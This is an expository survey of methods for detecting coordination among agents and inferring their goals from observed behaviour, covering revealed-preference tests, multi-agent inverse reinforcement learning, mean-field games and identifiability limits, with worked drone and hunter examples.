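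Snow and Krishnamurthy propose using the recovered functions to predict how the drones will respond to a new signal. The actual response would then help the observer estimate the weights and so infer which drones the group favours, a possible clue to its leadership. In their simulations, three agents chose ten responses, each with two components. The true utilities were simple formulas, such as the product or sum of the components, and the recovered functions had broadly similar shapes.

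The 2022 experiment was more demanding because the target observed the network's total power but only part of each radar's output, between 10% and 100%. A coordinated network of three radars passed the test. Snow and colleagues then ran the test on 100 records in which every radar's output was random. It rejected 95 and wrongly accepted five.

### Allowing for noise

A small measurement error can make the data violate an inequality that the agents' true choices satisfy, so an exact test would reject many coordinated groups. Snow and Krishnamurthy (2023), in *Statistical Detection of Coordination in a Cognitive Radar Network*, therefore measure how far the record is from passing the test. They add a slack term, λₜⁱΦ, to the right-hand side of every inequality and find the smallest Φ that makes all of them solvable. This smallest Φ is the size of the apparent violation, in units of the budget.

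They then work out how large a violation noise alone could produce. If εₜⁱ is the error in the reading of agent i at time t, noise can account for a violation of at most:

Ψ = the largest value of αₜ · (εₜⁱ − εₛⁱ), over all agents and all pairs of times

The observer doesn't know the actual errors but may know their distribution, so she simulates them many times (500 in the published examples) and records Ψ each time. If Ψ reaches the observed Φ in only a small share of the simulations, noise is an unlikely explanation, so she rejects coordination. With a 5% threshold, she will wrongly reject a coordinated group at most 5% of the time, provided she has the right noise distribution.

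This guarantee limits how often the detector dismisses a real team, but the officer is likely to fear the opposite mistake, which is taking unrelated agents for a team. Snow and Krishnamurthy call dismissing a real team a false alarm because their test assumes coordination unless the evidence contradicts it. They give no limit on how often unrelated agents will pass the test. The 2023 paper claims that a group is coordinated whenever the violation is small enough for noise to explain, but their 2025 papers claim only the converse, that coordination keeps the violation within that limit.

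The simulations changed too. In 2023, the share of simulated Ψ values above the observed Φ fell towards zero for coordinated radars as the noise disappeared, so the detector would have rejected them when the readings were most accurate. This is hard to reconcile with the guarantee and may have been a numerical problem. In the 2025 simulations of three drones, with 300 runs, the share stayed at 1 for coordinated drones at every noise level tested. For drones that responded at random, the share rose with the noise, so they became more likely to pass the test.

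Noise also distorts the recovered utilities. The 2025 paper on Pareto-efficient coordination handles this with distributionally robust optimisation, which chooses the utilities that do best under the least favourable distribution within a fixed Wasserstein distance of the observed data. That distance is roughly how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The algorithm starts with provisional utilities, searches for the nearby dataset they fit worst, adds it to the constraints and solves again. In the simulations, it came within the chosen tolerance in about ten rounds.

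Snow and Krishnamurthy measured error as the largest gap between the efficient responses under the true utilities and those under the recovered utilities. With five observations and a noise variance of 1, the robust method reduced the average error from 6.03 to 5.10 and the worst-case error from 6.53 to 5.72. They present the method mainly as protection against the worst case, but it reduced the average error slightly more. Neither method's error changed much when the variance rose from 0.5 to 3, so even the lowest noise level may have been high enough to obscure most of the information in five observations.

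### Accounts that behave alike

Investigators looking for coordinated accounts on social media usually assume that accounts under common control behave alike. They list each account's actions, such as which links, hashtags and images it posted and when. They often give rare items more weight, since two accounts that share an obscure link have more in common than two that share the day's main headline. Then they score every pair of accounts for similarity, connect the pairs that score above a threshold, and look for clusters in the resulting network.

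A similarity network needs no prices or budgets, and it can pick a few dozen suspicious accounts out of many thousands. But because it measures resemblance, it would miss a teammate that behaves differently from the rest, such as a decoy. The revealed-preference test allows for agents with different tasks, because each can have its own utility.

Similarity networks also connect independent people who react to the same event. Suppose 10,000 football fans watch a match with four goals, and each fan has a 20% chance of posting the official clip of each goal within a minute of it. An investigator connects two accounts if they post the same clip in the same minute at least three times. Two fans acting independently have a probability of about 0.00025 of doing this. But there are almost 50 million pairs of fans, so the investigator should expect about 12,400 false connections.

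Raising the threshold or ignoring popular clips removes many false positives but also some real operations. It is better to compare the observed similarity with that expected among independent people who saw the same event. Identical spelling mistakes are stronger evidence of coordination than identical timing because a shared goal doesn't explain them.

### What a passed test shows

Common causes also affect the revealed-preference test. When the observer sees each drone's own manoeuvres, the inequalities for one drone do not involve the others, so the group passes whenever every drone passes separately. Suppose three rival companies each own one drone and limit how visible it may be. If all three drones face the same radar signal and each chooses its best manoeuvre within its own limit, the test will indicate coordination even though the drones choose separately.

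The report is correct in the technical sense. Agents who each do the best they can at common prices, like shoppers in a textbook market, reach a Pareto-efficient outcome without any contact with one another. Snow and Krishnamurthy suggest that an analyst could use the test to find out whether independent policies explain the drones' behaviour, but the test can't do that when the independent policies are good ones. The simulations didn't expose this problem because their uncoordinated agents behaved at random. Independent agents with sensible aims of their own would have been much harder to tell apart from coordinated ones.

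The joint limit offers better evidence, but the inequalities don't use it. If the drones share one limit, one drone can manoeuvre more only when the others manoeuvre less. The officer could check whether the drones' total manoeuvring stays constant while each drone's share changes. Three rivals with separate limits would produce that pattern only by coincidence.

Even a group that shares a limit may have no common goal. *Production Heterogeneity in Collective Labor Supply Models with Children* (2025) notes that a married couple in effect plays a repeated game, so an efficient division could also be a Nash equilibrium. Each partner might cooperate today only because the other could retaliate tomorrow. Pareto efficiency is compatible with sharply opposed interests, so two drones that divide a limited resource efficiently may be aiming for different depots.

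A failed test shows only that no fixed set of utilities of the assumed kind explains the choices at the prices the observer used. A team may still fail if it changes its target halfway through the record, wastes its budget, or responds to a second radar that the officer doesn't know about.

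## Recovering the rewards behind the behaviour

The utilities recovered from a household's purchases describe separate choices made at known prices. Inverse reinforcement learning deals with chains of choices, such as those of a drone in flight, where each choice changes what the drone can do next. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that maximises reward over time. The inverse problem starts with recorded behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

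The observer usually supplies a list of features, such as a drone's distance from depot A or from its nearest neighbour, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) states the standard test for a set of weights w. Find the policy that is best under w, and compare its feature totals with those in the record:

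E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ)] for the observed agent = E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ)] for the best policy under w

Here φ is the list of features, and γ is a discount factor that makes later steps count for less. If the totals differ, the observer adjusts the weights and tries again. Even a reward of zero everywhere passes this test, because it makes every policy equally good. Each method therefore needs a further rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. The choice of features matters just as much, because an officer who leaves the depots off her list can't discover that the drones' goal is to reach one.

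### What changes with several agents

The best action for one drone in a group depends on what the others will do, so the observer has to assume a solution concept, an account of how the agents respond to one another. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that Nash equilibrium is the most popular choice but does not allow for mistakes. In a quantal response equilibrium, agents can make mistakes. Each agent takes an action with probability proportional to exp(λ × the action's expected return), the same exponential rule that the hunters follow in *Theory of Minds*.

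The choice between these concepts can change the inferred rewards completely. Suppose two identical drones fly out every day, choose their depots independently, and each go to A on 80% of days. Let *a* be the extra value of A over B, and *b* the value of ending up at the same depot as the other drone. Going to A is then better than going to B by *a* + 0.6*b*, because the other drone is at A 80% of the time and at B 20%. Under quantal response with λ = 1, this advantage must equal ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Drones that prefer A and ignore each other fit the record (*a* = 1.39, *b* = 0), and so do drones that don't care about A but prefer to share a depot (*a* = 0, *b* = 2.31). In a Nash equilibrium, a drone that sometimes goes to each depot must be indifferent between them, so *a* + 0.6*b* = 0. If A is worth 3 more than B to the drones, they must also lose 5 by sharing a depot. The officer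 would then conclude that they avoid each other, although the record alone doesn't support that conclusion.

Yu and colleagues based their method, MA-AIRL, on a relative of quantal response in which agents take turns responding imperfectly to one another until their behaviour stabilises. A neural network learns to distinguish recorded actions from those of simulated agents, while the simulated agents learn to make their actions harder to distinguish. The method derives each agent's reward from the network's output. In simulated games, the recovered rewards correlated highly with the true ones. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several later methods that build on MA-AIRL or on its predecessor, which only imitated behaviour.

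Newer methods do not train networks against each other. *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) estimates how good each action is for an agent, averaged over what the others are likely to do. It reports gains, often of more than two to five times, over earlier multi-agent methods in three simulated settings. *MA-UITD* (2026) recovers a separate reward for each agent from a fixed set of recordings, which is closer to the officer's position. It also warns that in situations the group never entered, the recovered reward depends largely on the form of function the analyst chose. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that some methods can reproduce expert-like behaviour without guaranteeing that the rewards they learn are interpretable. *DIML* (2026), which cites Freihaut and Ramponi's analysis of how many rewards can fit the same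 equilibrium, instead looks for the shared mechanism that turns everybody's actions into payoffs. In a grain exchange, that mechanism would be the trading rules, which may reveal more about the exchange's owner than the traders' rewards do.

Large groups are still difficult. Ten drones with 100 possible positions each have 10²⁰ joint states, and *MA-UITD* leaves larger numbers of agents to future work.

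### One reward for a whole swarm

If the agents are all alike, the observer can avoid most of this growth. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Swarm Systems* (Šošić, KhudaBukhsh and colleagues, 2017) models a swarm as a swarMDP. The model starts with a prototype agent that has sets of local states, possible observations and actions, a reward that depends only on what the agent observes, and a policy that turns each observation into an action. The full model adds the number of agents, the probabilities of the whole swarm moving from one state to the next, and a rule for what each agent observes.

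The model makes two assumptions. The first, homogeneity, is that the agents are interchangeable. If two drones swap positions and headings, they also swap observations, and the swarm's future is otherwise unchanged. The second, locality, is that each agent sees only its own neighbourhood and decides based on what it sees.

From these assumptions, Šošić and colleagues prove that all agents share one value function, the total discounted reward that an agent can expect. Write V⁽¹⁾(s) for what drone 1 can expect when the swarm is in state s and every drone follows the same policy. Now exchange drones 1 and 2 to get a new state, σ(s). Drone 2 is in exactly the position that drone 1 was in, so:

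V⁽¹⁾(s) = V⁽²⁾(σ(s))

A drone, however, observes only o and not the swarm state s, so its expected reward is an average over all the swarm states that could have produced o. If the starting arrangement was just as likely with drones 1 and 2 exchanged, the same is true of the arrangement at every later moment, because the dynamics treat the drones alike. The two drones' averages for o then contain the same terms in a different order, so they are equal. Any two drones with the same observation therefore have the same expected reward, though it may differ between drones with different observations.

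This reduces the inverse problem to a single-agent problem. Most methods repeat three steps: find the best policy for the current reward, calculate what that policy earns, and adjust the reward by comparing the result with the recorded behaviour. The last step is the same for any number of agents, so Šošić and colleagues needed new versions of only the first two.

To find a policy, Šošić and colleagues let all agents share one table of how good each action is after each observation. At first, half the agents try random actions while the others take the best action known so far, and the share acting randomly falls to zero over 200 rounds. If the process settles, it reaches a symmetric Nash equilibrium, in which the shared policy is each agent's best response when all the others use it. They have no proof that the process always settles, though it did in all their simulations. To calculate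 a policy's reward, they average over the whole swarm, so a single recording of 200 agents provides 200 samples. Because neighbours influence each other, these samples are somewhat less informative than 200 independent ones. The adjustment step then picks the weights that maximise the recorded behaviour's lead in reward over every policy tried so far.

They tested the method on two standard models from physics. In the Vicsek model, 200 particles move at constant speed, and each turns towards the average heading of its neighbours with some random error. The learner received only each particle's angle relative to that average. It recovered a reward that was highest when a particle was aligned with its neighbours, and a swarm trained on this reward lined up almost as well as the original. A handwritten reward, given only for near-perfect alignment, did considerably worse, as did a reward learned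 from a single particle's record.

The other test used the Ising model, here a grid of 100 × 100 atoms that each point up or down and adopt the majority direction among their 24 nearest neighbours. The learned reward again favoured agreement, but it was neutral for an atom that disagreed with nearly all its neighbours. This makes some sense, because such an atom needs only one flip to agree with nearly all of them.

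But these particles follow an interaction rule and have no goals, and Šošić and colleagues say that the Vicsek model has no true reward to recover. The method returned a reward anyway, and would do so for any swarm. Its success therefore gives an observer a compact way to predict behaviour, but no evidence of a goal. The officer would also have to check that the method's assumptions hold. A decoy or a surveyor's drone breaks homogeneity, and a central controller breaks locality. Šošić and colleagues cannot rule out central control for an arbitrary group.

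### Learning from where a swarm ends up

An observer may have a record only of what a group achieved. *Show me what you want* (Gharbi, Kuckling and colleagues, 2023) uses such records, although its purpose is to program robots. Its method, Demo-Cho, takes five pictures of where 20 small wheeled robots should stand at the end of a three-minute mission. It describes each picture by the robots' distances from coloured patches of floor and from one another, and sorts these distances by size because the robots are interchangeable. It then infers a reward and designs control software to match.

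Gharbi and colleagues compared Demo-Cho with two design methods that received the true objective. In simulation, the three methods performed about equally well on all four missions, though Demo-Cho used fifty times as many simulation runs. All three did worse on physical robots, where Demo-Cho matched the others on three missions and, on the fourth, matched one and beat the other. In two missions, the true objective also rewarded speed. Demo-Cho still kept up with the other methods on these missions, although a picture of final positions cannot show speed.

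An observer can learn more from the recovered weights than from the performance. In a mission to gather on a black patch, closeness to that patch received the most weight, as one would hope. In another mission, the robots had to spread out and keep off three black patches, but Demo-Cho learned to reward having robots close to each patch. The robots still covered the floor acceptably in most runs, perhaps because a swarm that stays near three separate patches is already well spread out. An observer who inferred the mission from these weights would have wrongly concluded that the robots were supposed to stay near the patches.

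### Responding to the crowd

For very large populations, the observer can replace the individual agents with a distribution that gives the share of the population in each state. In a mean-field game, each agent responds to this distribution rather than to particular agents. At equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to the distribution, and everyone following that policy produces that same distribution.

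In 2018 Jiachen Yang and colleagues proposed recovering rewards from such a population by treating it as one decision maker whose state is the whole distribution. *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that this works only if the agents are fully cooperative. A single decision maker would choose the social optimum, the behaviour with the highest average reward. Self-interested agents generally don't reach it, so the method finds the wrong reward, because it looks for one that would make their behaviour optimal for the group.

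Mistaking self-interested drones for a cooperative swarm can halve the estimated cost of crowding. Suppose each drone in a large swarm can take a long route, at a cost of 10, or a gorge, at a cost of 15 times the share of the swarm inside it. If each drone minimises its own cost, two-thirds of them use the gorge, where the cost is then also 10. An observer who believes that the swarm minimises its average cost will look for the crowding cost c that makes two-thirds the best share. If x is the share in the gorge, the average cost is cx² + 10(1 − x), which is lowest at x = 10/(2c), so she infers that c = 7.5, half the true figure. A cooperative swarm with the true figure would have sent only a third of its drones through the gorge. From her estimate, she would expect a drone that had lost contact with the others to prefer the gorge strongly, when it is in fact indifferent.

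Chen and colleagues write that a unique equilibrium is also the social optimum. The gorge is a counterexample, since its only equilibrium is two-thirds and its optimum is a third. The bias they found is therefore probably more common than they suggest.

Their own method works with individuals. It estimates the distribution by counting how often the recorded agents were in each state, holds that distribution fixed, and looks for a reward under which the recorded policy is a best response to it. In five simulated models with 100 agents each, they changed the environment after learning and measured how far behaviour under the recovered reward departed from behaviour under the true one. In a model of firms investing in quality, the departure was 0.31 for the individual method and 1.13 for the population method. In a model of spreading malware, it was 0.41 and 1.47. In a version of rock-paper-scissors,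 it was 7.09 and 7.55, a negligible difference given the variation between runs. The methods also differed little in the two cooperative models, as the theory predicts, but the individual method needed fewer recordings because each one provides 100 individual histories.

Later work estimates how cooperative the agents are from the data. Cao, Dayanıklı and Shi (2026), in *Inverse Learning of the Altruism and Cost Level*, add a parameter ranging from pure self-interest to full altruism, and recover it together with the agents' private costs from noisy simulated observations. Estimating both requires more informative data. In the gorge, for example, selfish drones with a crowding cost of 15 divide in exactly the same way as altruistic drones with a cost of 7.5. *Inverse reinforcement learning for indefinite mean-field social optimization with multiplicative noise* (2026) studies the fully cooperative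 case and calls it unexplored, which is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' account of the 2018 method.

### Estimating hidden motion and objectives together

Most of these methods start from a clean record of states and actions. An observer with noisy or incomplete readings could first reconstruct the likeliest paths and then look for rewards that explain them. Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2023), in *Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations*, argue for doing both at once. Their method searches for objectives θ, states x and control inputs u that solve:

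maximise p(y | x, u), subject to (x, u) being a Nash equilibrium of the game with objectives θ

Here y stands for the readings. The constraint lets the method use knowledge of the game to correct errors in the readings. If a radar reading puts one drone on a path that would make no sense given where the others were going, the method can attribute the reading to noise. An observer who estimates the paths first and infers the objectives afterwards has to explain that noise as behaviour.

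Peters and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulated traffic. Each vehicle's objective was a weighted sum of five terms: distance from its destination near the end of the run, closeness to other vehicles, speed, turning and acceleration. With two vehicles and perfect readings, both approaches recovered the weights. The researchers then generated 880 noisy records at 22 levels of noise. The joint method always produced usable weights, but the sequential method produced weights too distorted to simulate for 104 records, and for 218 when the readings left out the vehicles' speeds.

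The gap was wider when the observer saw only the beginning of an encounter. After observing 5 of 25 time steps, the joint method predicted the vehicles' next moves better than the sequential method did after observing 15. The sequential method did worse because it treats the last observed moment as the end of the game. In one case, a vehicle turned left early to avoid a collision that would have happened much later. The sequential method could explain the turn only by an extreme aversion to the other vehicle, and it predicted that the two would speed away from each other. The joint method includes the unobserved future in the game, so it could explain the turn by a modest aversion.

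It also handled five cars on a motorway, using the last five seconds of readings to predict the next ten. It takes longer to run than the sequential method, and because it checks only local conditions for an equilibrium, it may settle on a poor solution if it starts from a bad guess. The simulated drivers also played exactly the kind of equilibrium the method assumes, in which each commits to a course of action in advance, but real drivers or drones may not behave this way.

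A more serious problem for the officer is that she wants to know where each drone is going, but in the two-vehicle tests the method was given each vehicle's destination and estimated how the vehicle traded speed against safety on the way there. She could run the method once for every possible assignment of drones to depots and compare how well each one fits the readings, but ten drones and two depots would require 1,024 runs.

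## Goals that no amount of observation can tell apart

Even if the officer made all 1,024 runs with perfect readings, several assignments of goals might fit equally well. More data reduces the effect of noise, but it can't distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same data. A group's goals are identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of it would leave only one possible answer. They usually aren't identifiable from watching the group alone.

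### One record, three explanations

Suppose two drones fly out every morning. Each can go to depot A or depot B, and for a year both have gone to A. Here are three sets of rewards that could lie behind this, with drone 1's reward first:

| Where the drones go | Common goal | Private goals | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both to A | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Drone 1 to A, drone 2 to B | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
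| Drone 1 to B, drone 2 to A | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Both to B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Drones with a common goal want to destroy A, which takes both of them. Drones with private goals each have their own reason to go to A, whatever the other does. Indifferent drones have no preference about where they go, and perhaps go to A because they went there on the first day. If one drone switched to B on its own, its payoff would fall from 1 to 0 in the first two cases and stay at 0 in the third. Neither drone can gain by switching alone, so going to A together is a Nash equilibrium in all three cases. Observing the same flights for a second year would not show which goals the drones have.

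Even if the drones choose A every day for a year, the officer can rule out indifference only by assuming something about how indifferent drones choose. If they would toss a coin each morning, she could rule it out within two weeks. But indifferent drones following a habit or a standing order would produce the same record.

The hypotheses make different predictions for a day when drone 2 is broken down, but the officer has never seen one. Drone 1 would still go to A if it had its own goal there, but would have no reason to go if it needed drone 2's help.

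### Rewards that change no decision

Doubling all of a drone's rewards, or adding 5 to each, doesn't change its best choice. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, regard this ambiguity as harmless because the drone still ranks the outcomes in the same order. That is fair for one agent, but in a group the ambiguity means that the officer can't tell which drone cares more about A.

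Rewards can also cancel out over time. Suppose a drone loses 5 points when it enters a gorge and gets them back when it leaves. Without discounting, every route through the gorge has the same total reward as before, so the drone flies as it would without these two rewards. Anyone who looked only at the penalty for entering would conclude that the drone's goal includes avoiding gorges.

With several agents, one can also add to drone 1's reward any amount that depends only on what drone 2 does. For example, the common goal in the table can be changed by subtracting 5 from drone 1's reward whenever drone 2 goes to A. Drone 1 then gets −4 if both go to A and −5 if it switches to B, so it still goes to A. But its reward would be much higher if drone 2 stayed away. If the drones choose independently, no record of their choices will show whether drone 2's arrival helps or hurts drone 1, which is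 a problem for an observer trying to tell teammates from rivals.

### Equilibria and options the observer never sees

A record of agents in one equilibrium doesn't show whether they prefer it, as with the drones that kept right in the gorge. If drones that only want to stay together switch from A to B, the officer may report a new goal when only the convention has changed.

The record also gives no information about how the drones value a depot C beyond their range, since choosing A over B shows only that A is at least as good as B. As a remedy, Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Amin and Singh that involves watching an optimal agent in environments that cover every way its actions could affect the world. This is difficult even for one drone. In a group, the unseen options also include joint ones, such as two drones leaving their usual depot together.

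### Unknown departures from rationality

Everything so far assumes that the drones are good at achieving their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption. They describe an agent as a reward function R and a planner p, a procedure that turns any reward function into a policy. They suppose that the observer knows the agent's whole policy π and is looking for pairs (p, R) with p(R) = π. Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because one possible planner outputs π whatever the reward.

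A drone that flies to A might therefore have no goal and fly there regardless. It might have a goal that rewards exactly the moves it makes, and always choose the move with the highest immediate reward. Or its goal might reward the opposite moves, and it might always choose the move that serves that goal least.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of an object. A short program can recover the policy from any pair that fits by applying the planner to the reward, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The odd explanations above each take only a few more lines than the policy, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing the true reward, and having the planner reverse it back before using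 it, gives another pair that is about as simple as the true one but has the opposite goal. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a drone whose goal is to destroy A from one whose goal is to protect A but whose planner reverses that goal.

Program length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the program for the true pair is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by assuming a "reasonable" language, which seems fair. They also conjecture that any sensible account of a human is more complex than the odd ones, because it has to describe many biases. This conjecture is less convincing for drones, whose planning may be simple.

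To get further, the observer needs normative assumptions, which observed behaviour can't supply on its own. The officer might assume that the drones' engineers tested them before use, and so rule out the hypothesis that their planner does everything backwards. People make such assumptions about one another all the time.

### What one equilibrium leaves open

Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, grant that the agents are rational and ask what an observer can learn from a single Nash equilibrium. The feasible reward set contains every reward function under which the observed strategies form an equilibrium. Suppose the equilibrium is pure, meaning that nobody chooses at random. The condition on agent i's reward, slightly adapted from theirs so that it agrees with their own example, is:

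Rᵢ(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − L(s, a), whenever all the other agents follow the equilibrium

V can be any function of the state, and its terms allow rewards that cancel out over time, like the toll on the gorge. L is what agent i loses by its choice of action, which is zero for the equilibrium action and zero or more for any other. If another agent leaves the equilibrium, the condition doesn't apply and Rᵢ can be anything.

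If ten drones each choose once between two depots, there are 1,024 combinations of choices, so each drone's reward table has 1,024 entries. The condition compares two of those entries and does not constrain the other 1,022.

Freihaut and Ramponi illustrate the consequences with a stag hunt. Two hunters each get 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare, and 0 if they choose differently. An observer sees both hunt stag. In one feasible alternative, each gets 2 if both hunt stag, 0 if they choose differently, and −1 if both hunt hare. Stag is then the best choice whatever the other hunter does, so both hunting hare is no longer an equilibrium. In another, each still gets 2 if both hunt stag, but a lone hare hunter also gets 2, the abandoned stag hunter gets −1, and two hare hunters get −10 each. One hunting stag and the other hare is then also an equilibrium, so the observer might expect the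 hunters to split up, even though that is not an equilibrium of the original game.

Freihaut and Ramponi consider accepting only rewards that fit every equilibrium of the true game. But the observer would have to know what those equilibria are, and finding even one is intractable in general. They turn instead to entropy-regularised games, in which each agent gets a bonus for being unpredictable. Agents then follow the exponential rule of quantal response, so the frequency of each action shows how good it is. In a game with one decision, agent 1's choice probabilities μ and agent 2's choice probabilities ν satisfy:

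Σ ν(b) R(a, b) = (1/λ) ln μ(a) + a constant

Here λ is agent 1's sensitivity to reward, and the sum runs over agent 2's actions b. Agent 1's behaviour therefore determines the average reward of each of its actions, up to a constant, given what agent 2 usually does.

In the stag hunt with sensitivities of 0.5 and 1, hunter 1 chooses stag 78% of the time and hunter 2 chooses it 89% of the time. Suppose the observer knows the sensitivities and knows that the two hunters' rewards are symmetric. Let x be the advantage of stag when the other hunts stag, and y the advantage of hare when the other hunts hare. Then:

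0.89x − 0.11y = 2.58

0.78x − 0.22y = 2.14

The solution is about x = 3 and y = 1, which is correct and rules out both misleading alternatives. It gives only these two differences, not the four rewards themselves. The equations can be solved only because the hunters differ in sensitivity. If both had chosen stag equally often, the two equations would have been the same. Without symmetry, there would be four unknown differences and still only two equations. With ten drones, each drone's choices give one equation about a table of 1,024 rewards.

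Freihaut and Ramponi also say that regularisation guarantees a single equilibrium, but this requires enough randomness. In the last section's example, two drones that were rewarded only for being together went to A on 80% of days. Going there on 20% of days would also have been an equilibrium, with the same rewards and sensitivity.

Rewards are easier to identify if they are linearly separable, meaning that each agent's reward is the sum of a part that depends on its own action and a part that depends on the other agent's. An agent's own action doesn't change the second part, so its choices reveal differences in the first. If the game is also zero-sum, so that one agent's gain is the other's loss, the other agent's choices reveal the rest. Freihaut and Ramponi conclude that an observer could then recover the reward up to an additive constant. These conditions exclude most of the groups that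 interest the officer, because zero-sum opponents have no common goal and a separable reward can't represent the goal of taking a depot that falls only if the drones arrive together.

They also calculate how many samples would be enough to estimate the feasible set. For a pure equilibrium, apart from logarithmic factors, the number grows in proportion to:

γ² R² S |A₁| … |Aₙ| / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²)

R is the largest possible reward, S is the number of states, and |A₁| to |Aₙ| are the numbers of actions open to each agent. The tolerated error, ε, is the most that any agent could gain in the true game by departing from the behaviour derived from the recovered reward. Adding a drone with two possible actions doubles the number of samples, and halving ε quadruples it. Raising the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.99, which makes the agents look about ten times as far ahead, multiplies the number of samples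 by roughly 12,000. The bound for two agents in an entropy-regularised game also divides by Δ⁴, where Δ is a lower limit on the probability of any action. If the rarest action has a probability of 1% instead of 10%, this bound is 10,000 times higher.

These figures assume that the observer can sample any state and joint action at will, which the officer can't. They also describe how quickly an estimate approaches the feasible set, which doesn't shrink with more samples.

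### Theories that fit almost any behaviour

Economists faced the same problem when they asked what evidence could refute their theories. John Ledyard's *The scope of the hypothesis of Bayesian equilibrium* (1986) found that almost any behaviour is an equilibrium of some game in which players have private information. The result assumes that the players' prior beliefs give every possibility a positive probability, and that nobody plays a dominated strategy, meaning one that does worse than some other strategy whatever the other players do. Under these assumptions, one can adjust each player's utilities, without changing how the player ranks the outcomes, so that the observed strategies form an equilibrium.

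For example, suppose a drone prefers attacking A with a partner to attacking B alone, and prefers either to arriving at A alone. The partner turns up with probability 0.3. If the three outcomes are worth 10, 2 and 0, the drone should go to A, because 0.3 × 10 is more than 2. If they are worth 10, 5 and 0, it should go to B. An officer who knows only the ranking could explain either choice.

Even knowing the rewards exactly isn't enough to predict what agents will do if they can make any kind of mistake. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) considers players whose estimates of their payoffs contain random errors that average zero. Suppose site A is worth 10 more than site B to a drone, yet the drone flies to B on 90% of days. An analyst can explain this by assuming that the drone overestimates B's value by 11 on those days and underestimates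 it by 99 on the rest. These errors average zero and reproduce the drone's behaviour.

Haile and colleagues prove that some set of errors can do this for any finite game and any behaviour in which every action has a positive probability. The result still holds if the errors for different actions must either be independent or have identical distributions. Requiring both, as the usual exponential rule does, restricts the behaviour somewhat, because a better action must then be at least as likely as a worse one. The fit of such a model to a single game is therefore evidence mainly about the assumed errors, and Haile and colleagues recommend testing it across related games. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey accept that the errors need restrictions and propose modelling the noisy responses directly in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2005). *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (Melo, Pogorelskiy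 and Shum, 2019) presents a test that doesn't require a particular formula for the errors.

In a market, the difficulty comes from adding up traders' demands. Excess demand is the amount of each good that traders want at given prices, minus the amount they own. In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that, with enough traders, assuming that each one maximises utility places almost no restriction on how total excess demand varies with prices. Total excess demand must have a value of zero at every set of prices, and it must not change when all prices double. Apart from that, any continuous pattern is possible as long as no price is close to zero.

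*Three Lectures on the Walrasian Hypotheses for Exchange Economies* (Brown, 1997) describes Kirman and Koch's stronger result that any such pattern can arise even if all the traders have the same preferences and own the goods in the same proportions, differing only in how much they own. The similarity among members that makes a swarm easier to analyse therefore doesn't help an observer who sees only totals.

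Brown and Matzkin (1996), in *Testable Restrictions on the Equilibrium Manifold*, showed that a little information about individuals can make the theory testable again. Their observer knows the prices, each person's income and the total quantities, but not who consumed what. In the example of Ann and Ben, each day's totals cost 5 at that day's prices, and the other day's totals would have cost 4. Those purchases were easy to explain by assuming that Ann bought everything on one day and Ben bought everything on the other. But if the observer knows that Ann had 4.8 of the 5 to spend each day, no pair of utility functions explains the record. Whatever she bought on the second day was part of that day's total, so it would have cost at most 4 at the first day's prices, and she could have bought it then with money left over. She could also have bought her first day's goods on the second day with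 money left over, so her choices contradict each other however the goods were divided.

In general, Brown and Matzkin write down Afriat's inequalities for every trader, add the budgets and the condition that individual purchases sum to the totals, and eliminate the unknowns algebraically, which leaves conditions on the observable data. The elimination can take impractically long, so they derive the conditions only for pairs of observations. A longer record can satisfy these conditions for every pair even when no explanation fits the whole record.

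*Testable implications of general equilibrium theory* (Chiappori, Ekeland and colleagues, 2002) shows that an observer who knows how equilibrium prices depend on what each person owned at the start can usually recover every person's preferences, provided that spending on each good responds to income in a suitably non-linear way. *Global identification from the equilibrium manifold under incomplete markets* (Carvajal and Riascos, 2004) reaches a similar result under different conditions, even when markets are incomplete. But if the observer knows only the total owned by everybody, Chiappori and colleagues find that the restrictions disappear once there are at least as many people as goods. By analogy, the officer might learn more from each drone's battery level than from a better measurement of where the whole swarm is heading.

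### A rule in place of a goal

All these theories assume that there are goals to find. The drones may instead be following an interaction rule, and Lu, Maggioni and colleagues (2018), in *Nonparametric inference of interaction laws in systems of agents from trajectory data*, show how to recover one from recorded movements. In their simplest model, the other agents attract or repel each agent:

velocity of agent i = (1/N) Σ φ(rᵢⱼ)(xⱼ − xᵢ)

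Here xᵢ is agent i's position and rᵢⱼ is its distance from agent j. The unknown function φ is positive at distances where agents attract each other and negative where they repel. The estimate is the φ that predicts the recorded velocities with the smallest squared error. Because φ depends on only one number, the rate at which the estimate improves with more recordings doesn't depend on the size of the group. In a simulation of seven particles that repelled one another at short range and attracted at long range, the typical error in φ was about 7%. The estimated φ also accurately predicted the movements of 28 particles.

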